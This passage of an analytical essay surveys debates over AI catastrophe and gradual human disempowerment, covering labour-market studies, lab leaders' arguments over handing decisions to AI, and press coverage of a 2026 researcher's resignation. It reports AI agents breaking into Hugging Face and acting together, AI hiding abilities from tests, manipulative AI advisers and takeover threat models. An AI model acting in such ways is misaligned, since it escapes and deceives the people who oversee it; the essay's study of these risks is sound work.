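Citizens are 30% better off, and the government has slightly more left for everything else (270 instead of 260). But before the change, a general strike could have directly cut state revenue by up to 60%, and idle factories would have cut it further. Now a strike threatens only 10% of revenue, and the machines keep running. Benefits have also risen from 28% of citizens' income to 82%, so the government can hurt citizens far more than they can hurt it. Citizens can still vote, but the government would lose much less than before by ignoring the result.

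The result depends on who owns the capital. If citizens held shares in the AI companies, they would have an income that did not come from the government. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who doubts that this would protect people for long. He gives the example of England's landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

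### Feedback, end states and remedies

A healthy institution could correct a failing one, as when a government regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the failing one can also influence the healthy one. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape public policy and public attitudes. Attempts to correct one institution can also create problems in another. In the example above, benefits supported household incomes but made households dependent on the state. Letting the state control AI-generated culture would give it power over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct control of the state would leave it more exposed to whatever was shaping their opinions.

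The paper's distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment applies to politics and culture as well as the economy. In a state where people had lost only relative power, crime might be low and public services excellent. Politicians would still win elections, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what existing laws meant. Under absolute disempowerment, people could not follow the law without AI help, and the state would treat human involvement as a source of error or a security risk.

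Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Artists from these peoples have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures are marginal within modern states. The comparison shows that a culture can flourish without much power, although Indigenous peoples lost theirs through conquest rather than convenience. In the extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems would make culture mainly for one another, and people could neither understand it nor benefit from it.

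Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. He expected industries to automate until they could sustain an economy without people, and he placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

Kulveit and colleagues propose starting with measurement. Governments could track AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and watch whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. They could also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenues to pay for human participation in important sectors. The researchers expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Each would cost companies some profit,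 so companies would look for ways round it, and countries that refused to adopt the limits would gain an advantage.

They also suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates to argue for individuals' interests. Their most ambitious proposal is research into "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole civilisation of people and AI systems, not just one machine, serving human interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

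### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Kulveit and colleagues describe how society can go on functioning smoothly while people lose control of it, whereas Kasirzadeh describes a society that breaks down. Her 2040 scenario ends with blackouts on three continents. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

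At first, criminals break into internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities. Later, networks of such devices can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Few of the expected new jobs appear because AI systems maintain and improve themselves, and a universal basic income fails because corporations resist taxation. The richest 0.1% come to control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy splits into blocs led by the United States and China, and surveillance makes people afraid to express dissent.

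Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but because economies recovered, it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control, but this example has the same limitation. On 6 May that year, automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values, and prices rebounded within half an hour. Markets that had grown dependent on trading algorithms over years failed within minutes. That supports Kasirzadeh's claim that slow changes can lead to a sudden breakdown,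 but the quick rebound means the crash isn't evidence for a collapse without recovery.

Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would combine. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason for more monitoring. She proposes that separate bodies watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system.

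### What the labour market shows so far

Both accounts include an early step that researchers can already look for, the displacement of workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published by Axios, reports a November 2026 estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. The two groups estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

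Another Burning Glass analysis found a pattern a little like the one in the invented country above. According to a Greek news report, Ημέρα's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), employment in finance, insurance, information technology and professional services has fallen by about 2% since late 2022, while real output has grown by about 16%. These figures do not show how the extra income was split between workers and owners, which is what matters for the argument about bargaining power.

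Several studies suggest that most of the harm is falling on young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. In the exposed occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it. Vibration's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), a French report from November, puts the Stanford researchers' gap at 19% and notes their caution that a correlation does not prove AI is solely responsible. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations. Workers there were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were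 not losing jobs any faster.

Other researchers find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This can be compatible with findings that employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, because graduates who take jobs in other occupations instead are not unemployed.

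The timing also makes it harder to blame AI alone. A Russian report, *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026), describes a working paper that found unemployment risk in AI-exposed American occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

European evidence is similarly divided. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found full-time employment among people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen 14% since 2022, even though total employment in those occupations grew. Eurofound, an EU agency, examined all 27 member states and found no disproportionate effect on young people.

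The studies make it plausible that AI has slowed the hiring of young people in some office jobs, though the size of the effect is disputed. They are far from proving disempowerment. The 1.5 million missing jobs are about 4.5% of the number the trend predicted, and part of that gap may have nothing to do with AI. Evidence of disempowerment would have to show a lasting fall in labour's share of national income, governments depending less and less on taxing wages, and workers and voters losing the power to change policy, none of which these studies measured.

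### Will new work appear?

Economists who doubt the gradual view point out that technology has always created jobs as well as destroying them. *Workforce in motion* (2026), by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues at the McKinsey Global Institute, suggests that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, though about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Employers around the world expect 217 million new jobs and 128 million lost ones by 2032, according to a World Economic Forum survey reported in IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026). The employers attribute about 19 million of the gains and 18 million of the losses to AI.

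Some of the new work already exists. *Nahradí AI lidské zaměstnance?* (EuroZprávy.cz) reports that the software company Salesforce laid off 4,000 customer-support staff but says 20,000 of its employees now hold AI-related positions that did not exist a year ago. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, from the blog SmarterArticles (2026), describes a survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI. However, the survey would miss much of the damage that the Burning Glass researchers describe, because people who were never hired for a job would not report losing one.

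Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. AI could take over that decision too, and then do whatever new jobs appeared. The employers' forecast does not contradict them, because it ends in 2032 and the largest job gains it predicts are in farming, construction and nursing, where much of the work is physical. The disagreement is about whether machines will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people can. Past automation can't settle that, because no earlier machine came close to doing so. If people keep a substantial set of tasks that others will pay well for, they also keep the power to strike and their importance as taxpayers, and the argument that they will be disempowered becomes much weaker.

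Governments could try to preserve work. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, to spend the gains from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling prefers this to cash payments because workers with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions. If taxes on AI profits paid those wages, the workers would still depend on the state, like the benefit recipients in the invented country, but unlike those recipients they could go on strike.

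### Could people stop it?

If every AI system did what its users wanted, people could presumably ask their systems how to keep control. The systems would warn them about the long-term effects of each new automation and help them design better institutions. This is a strong objection to the idea that people would lose control without noticing. Kulveit and colleagues' main answer is that noticing the danger might not be enough to avoid it. An insurer's AI could truthfully advise that mass automation will weaken democracy, but the insurer would still lose customers if it kept its human staff while competitors replaced theirs. Companies would have to coordinate to avoid this, and each AI system would be serving only its own user.

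Advice could help with coordination too. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing the AI delegates and investing in tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Such tools might let firms and governments strike agreements too complicated to negotiate today. The objection therefore has some force, if the tools arrive while people still have something to bargain with. Christiano is less hopeful about the advisers. In his "whimper" scenario, investors who try to use their profits to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

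Jedlička draws partly on history to support his objection that opposition is missing from the gradual account. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička expects a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy because of it. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions that AI will spread through them at different speeds and in different ways.

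He calls one possible outcome a "social singularity". In this scenario, people expect superintelligence and react so strongly that they change the course of AI development, perhaps before the technology exists. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

Jedlička also complains that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and argues that society's ability to correct itself wears down over time. The criticism applies better to Kulveit and colleagues, who mention protest mainly to explain how an AI-equipped state could suppress it. They answer the broader point about resistance by arguing that companies that profit from AI would spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion, and that any country that held back would lose ground to its rivals.

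History only partly supports Jedlička. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order for decades, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. His critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it does not show that the opposition would win. That would depend heavily on when people resisted. In the invented country, a general strike puts 60% of the state's revenue at risk before the change and 10% afterwards, so workers have more leverage beforehand, when they have less reason to strike.

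## Where do the two views disagree, and who rejects both?

Speed is one of five points on which the catastrophic and gradual views disagree. How long people have to resist depends on how fast AI improves, and Paul Christiano now expects far less time than he did when he described a slow failure in 2019. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), by that November Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year unless developers slowed down. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such rapid change.

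### Five points of disagreement

People who hold the catastrophic view tend to expect a sudden jump in capability once AI does most of the work of improving AI, while those who hold the gradual view expect slower change because firms and ministries take years to reorganise around new tools. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that forecasts of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Someone can accept that AI will take over most AI research and still doubt that a century of progress will follow in a decade. A jump in capability also doesn't guarantee that AI will revolt. It might only mean that the changes the gradual view describes, such as those at the insurer and the tax office, happen within five years.

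The views also differ over whether to fear one dominant system or many. The podcast host Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of AI doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues in Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market will keep any one AI from taking control of the future. His argument addresses only a single dominant AI, but people could also lose to many systems. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) imagines governments that control their own AI but still can't protect their citizens from the pollution and war caused by uncontrolled systems. The July break-in blurred the distinction further, since hundreds of agents acted together. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the danger is a swarm of models that tries to overthrow a government.

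The two views disagree about how much it would help if AI did as it was told. On the catastrophic view, this would remove most of the danger, while on the gradual view it could leave society on the same course. It also matters who gives the instructions. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, worries in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) that power will by default gather in the hands of a few organisations or of the AI itself. Obedient AI would not take power for itself, but a few organisations could still use it to do so.

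Pessimists in both camps expect people to notice the danger too late. Christiano thinks developers' risk assessment is too immature to catch a fast process going wrong. An expert in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* thinks the most dangerous case is a loss of control too gradual to notice. The security entrepreneur Zack Korman disagrees with both in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. He expects security failures to do damage well short of extinction and to give people plenty of chances to learn and intervene. Shapira answers that he can't see who at these companies has a stop button. Korman suggests that someone at another company would raise the alarm and, if necessary, the president would order a drone strike. People did discover and end the July attack, which supports Korman, but OpenAI staff had let the test continue after an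 alert in June.

The two views overlap more in their remedies than in their diagnoses. Christiano would pause progress in the algorithms behind the most advanced models until security and alignment catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants a slower pace but no halt. Kulveit and colleagues' proposals, such as taxing AI revenue, concern the economy and the state. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, now combines the two approaches. It would delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A halt to new models would not by itself stop employers from replacing staff with the models they already have.

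Future evidence could favour one side on each point.

| Question | Would favour the catastrophic view | Would favour the gradual view |
|---|---|---|
| Jump or slope? | Capabilities leap within months once AI runs AI research | AI runs AI research, but capabilities rise steadily while institutions hand over more work |
| One system or many? | One developer's lead keeps growing, or rival companies' agents join forces against people | Rival systems stay level and compete, and people's influence falls anyway |
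| Is obedience enough? | More capable models keep pursuing aims nobody gave them, whatever the training | Models do what their owners ask, and workers and voters lose influence anyway |
| Would there be warning? | Investigators find that a model hid dangerous abilities from every test | Officials track growing dependence for years, and no government manages to reverse it |
| Would a halt work? | People keep their influence while development stops | Existing models go on displacing people while development stops |

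### How both views could be true

Gradual and catastrophic harms could both happen, and the gradual ones could make the catastrophic ones easier. Laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on people who can oversee AI systems. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep that competence through practice, and that AI is now doing the work that gave them the practice. Suppose a bank's junior analysts stop checking loans by hand. Ten years later, the bank has no senior staff who could tell that its AI was hiding something. This can happen without any AI misbehaving, but it would make later misbehavior easier to get away with.

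A report listed among Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes how long-term trends could put society in a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control. *Engineering a Safer World* treats loss of control more as an unfolding process, possibly a vicious cycle, than as a single decisive moment. On that account, a takeover could happen at a specific time after a long buildup.

One person can hold both views. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Merion West in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he thinks the end of humanity is more likely than not on the current trajectory.

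Expert surveys sometimes merge the two outcomes. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers, in a single question, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A researcher who answers 10% may be thinking of extinction, a loss of power in which people still live comfortably, or some of each, so it is misleading to report that answer as a 10% chance of extinction.

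### The argument over handover

In late 2026 the AI companies began to argue publicly about handover, the deliberate transfer of decisions to AI. Handover involves no revolt, and somebody chooses it, unlike the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

A few writers openly defend handing decisions over to AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and revise their values, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is more reluctant, arguing that organisations that refuse to defer to AI become uncompetitive as it improves, and that beyond some level of capability people could not control it anyway.

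On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued against handing society over to AI. Days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI now mainly lacked practical know-how, not intelligence. He found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improved itself without limits or was a thousand times more capable than they are. He also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his conclusion: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

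Wang expresses both fears in his post, runaway self-improvement and a society that gives up its own authority, but writes little about remedies. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told his followers that Wang had not proposed a slowdown at Meta or government intervention. Fithian wants an immediate stop to training new frontier models and a negotiated deal with China, to give society time to adapt to the AI it already has. In a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang said that Meta had delayed a model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of self-improving AI.

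Three days after Wang's first post, Axios reported that rival executives were objecting to the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios attributed the view to some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. These employees supposedly believe that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff think, because the sources were anonymous and the executives who objected run competing companies. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has repeatedly called for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

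Amodei called the charge "absurd" in a reply that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length. He argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, because people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, even if an autocrat decided faster or better. He distinguished AI that governs from AI that does a job, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He accepted limits on some jobs too, and did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* adds that he dismissed some rivals' talk of human agency as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they sell the same kind of automation.

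Driving is clearly a job rather than a form of governing, but the distinction is less clear for assessing taxes, drafting laws or advising a minister. Kulveit and colleagues worry that doing enough of these jobs amounts to governing. In July, Barak noted that Amodei's own essay *Machines of Loving Grace* raises the possibility of a future economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources to people. Barak thought this looked close to a benevolent dictator, though he acknowledged that Amodei had expressed deep uncertainty about the idea.

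Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, also rejected handover. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had called handover "the silent consensus", which Leike denied and disavowed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay in which Ball imagined "self-sovereign" AI agents that earn money and buy their own computing power.

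In a later reply, Barak offers a way to keep control, which Mowshowitz summarises as using monitoring and aligned AI systems to keep misaligned ones below the level at which they could endanger the world. This requires the defenders to stay ahead, and EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* explains why that is uncertain. Better AI is better at both catching misbehaviour and hiding it, and developers who fall behind lose the trustworthy assistants they need to catch up. Barak thinks the current path leads to a loss of control. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

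On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman committed OpenAI to a similar principle. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for competition to prevent a concentration of power. Mowshowitz is unimpressed by all of this. He believes that most AI leaders don't want a handover but have no workable alternative, and the only better plan he knows is not to build superintelligence. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that the organisations that gave more of themselves to the technology have been the ones to succeed. This is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it is present at OpenAI even though the company's leaders say they oppose handover.

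*Types of Handoff to AIs* separates handing over decisions from handing over trust, because either can happen without the other. For example, managers might approve every plan themselves but rely on an AI's assurance that the plan is safe. Someone who holds the catastrophic view would worry that the assurance is false, while someone who holds the gradual view would worry even if it were true, because the managers might no longer be able to decide without it.

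### The present-harms view

Unlike everyone in the handover dispute, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein does not take superintelligence seriously. "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists," she wrote on Bluesky, according to Common Dreams.

Researchers in AI ethics have argued along these lines for years. The best known is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* lists the harms that concern this group, including biased facial recognition and hiring software, exploited workers, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, the environmental cost of data centres and the power of a few technology companies.

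Critics who put present harms first do so partly because of the evidence. When biased software rejects an applicant, investigators can examine the software, name the company that sold it and demand compensation, whereas a forecast of extinction offers no victim to compensate or product to withdraw. These critics also consider who gains from the forecast. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. If the public believes that, it has a reason to leave the companies in charge. Some critics add that talk of extinction distracts audiences from present harms, a claim researchers can test.

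Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, gave the usual reply from the catastrophic side. Kasirzadeh recounts that he told CNN his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". A large future danger can deserve attention while smaller ones are already doing harm. But his answer doesn't address the argument about evidence or the question of who benefits from the warnings. On that second point, some critics of the companies accept the danger and still share the ethicists' anger. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* condemns AI firms for deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent.

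Kasirzadeh thinks the gradual view can reconcile the two camps. She argues that researchers usually sort AI risks by how far they reach and whether society can recover, and rarely ask how ethical harms might grow into existential ones. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together change the climate. Her argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about surveillance and manipulation now. Gebru's allies might still object that, on this view, wrongly rejecting an applicant matters as an early sign of collapse, when it is wrong whether or not a collapse follows.

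### The normal-technology view

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but they reject the picture of AI as a separate species that chooses its own future. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it.

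Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention without speeding up the other two. Factories, for instance, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their layout around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 cases where software is used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

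Safety is one reason for the delay. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was using doctors' diagnoses to predict the disease. Mistakes like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Even where errors matter less, many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, so the history is stronger evidence for slow adoption.

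If AI spreads this slowly, institutions have time to respond, as regulators did when they introduced circuit breakers after the Flash Crash. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience over drastic measures such as restricting who may build advanced AI, which they think would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They also doubt that automation will make human labour unnecessary, because once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do.

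Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised part of their view after the break-ins of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now call for companies to be liable for what their agents do, and for more investment in AI control, meaning security methods that limit what agents can do. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

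They say the incidents support their central claim of continuity, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. Christiano, by contrast, thinks the agents did almost what they would do in an attempted takeover, and that the main things missing were the ambition to take over and the tendency to see humans as obstacles. The next serious incident would be better evidence than either reading of the July incidents, because it would show whether misbehaviour still comes to light early and whether companies have changed their practices.

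People who hold the catastrophic view also argue that slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers little protection against a system that escapes from the laboratory where its makers are testing it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede some of this in their admission about development risks. *AI is not normal technology* instead disputes the inference that AI resembles past technologies if its impacts arrive gradually. A technology could spread as slowly as electricity and still have different effects in the end.

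Slow adoption doesn't reassure supporters of the gradual view, because they expect people to lose control through it. They would ask how people whose main work is controlling AI will stay good at it after machines have taken over the tasks that taught them. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately limit their forecast, writing that they don't know what will come after the period they describe and that predicting it now would be like trying to foresee computers at the start of the industrial revolution. The worst outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe may come after that period, so a long stretch of normal-looking progress would fit both accounts.

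## How does the press present the takeover view?

The warning that AI could kill everyone became mainstream news two months before technology executives argued over handover. Researchers had issued similar warnings since 2023, and some had made headlines, but none had spread as far.

### The earlier waves

The first large wave of coverage came in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May Hinton left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME put "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

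A quieter period followed, although researchers kept resigning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares how many views their posts drew on the social platform X. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about a million views in two days. The September 2026 post by Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, passed 100 million views within days. These figures measure attention on one platform, not the amount of news coverage.

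Yudkowsky and Soares's book brought the subject back to the review pages in September 2025, and critics disagreed about how seriously to take it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024. He answered questions about extinction on CNN eight months later.

### September 2026

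Extinction had already begun to appear in the news when Coxon resigned. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders, who was preparing a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, said that AI was escaping its makers' control. Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "An Alien Mind". *‘AI could kill all humans’*, in Financial Express, reports that OpenAI's internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

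Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, posted his thread on Tuesday 8 September, after giving the story to the Wall Street Journal. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood them but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories to slow down, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary.

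Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

Politicians responded within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Sanders promised to introduce legislation soon. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Television responded just as fast. On 9 September, PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) gave the story seven minutes, with a Wall Street Journal reporter as the guest. The word "ignoring" fits poorly with the programme's own summary, in which Coxon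 says that the industry understands the risks and is going ahead anyway. Coxon gave interviews to CNN, CBS, WIRED, TIME and Axios.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace and gave CNN's Anderson Cooper an interview. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* prints long extracts, including his remark, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also pointed out that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed the call to slow down. On Sunday CBS broadcast its own interview, which its website headlined *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei: "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*.

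The story changed direction in five days. It began when an employee accused the companies of recklessness, and by the weekend the heads of the companies were asking for a slowdown. On Monday, Vice-President JD Vance said he found it a little strange that so many AI companies were begging for regulation.

### Six reports from the first days

Six reports from six outlets illustrate how journalists handled the story. They are examples rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how common any feature was.

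The calmest headline is from an Associated Press story on the PBS website, Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Fortune quoted Coxon in the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Axios offered to explain how AI could kill us all, "if the worst fears come true". CBS News quoted an expert who thought AI was close to outsmarting humans. The conservative site Townhall went furthest with *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (2026). The technology site Gizmodo mocked the affair in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

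Coxon made a claim about what AI developers believe, but Townhall's headline presents it as his own forecast about superintelligence. The change is small, but it replaces a claim that a reporter could check by asking some developers with one that nobody can check before 2030.

The leads differ less than the headlines. Huamani, Nolan and Townhall all open with the resignation, and CBS News opens with a "troubling warning" from a former researcher. Axios opens with researchers who "shook the world" by publicly admitting the danger. Gizmodo opens by saying that Coxon will not profit if his statements raise Anthropic's value.

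The table sorts each report by Entman's four functions.

| Report | Main sources | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani, on PBS | Coxon's posts | AI could escape human control | Companies racing one another and foreign rivals | They are not acting responsibly (Coxon) | Only the companies' own precautions |
| Nolan, in Fortune | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Pachocki, a survey of researchers | Nobody can reliably align superintelligence | The race and commercial pressure | They are not acting responsibly (Coxon) | Slower development, binding rules, pressure from staff |
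| Axios | Coxon, Altman, several people's estimates, an international safety report | People misuse AI, or AI goes rogue | Self-improvement, misalignment, pressure from investors | Some recent AI agents acted "maliciously" | Kill switches and other safeguards |
| CBS News | Two researchers who fear loss of control, two more sceptical experts, Sanders | People lose control, or a few companies gain too much of it | An unrestrained race without an adequate plan | The situation is "insane" (Kokotajlo) | A ban on superintelligence |
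| Townhall | Coxon's posts | Superintelligence could wipe out humanity | A race to get there first | They are not acting responsibly (Coxon) | Agreements between laboratories, perhaps a temporary ban |
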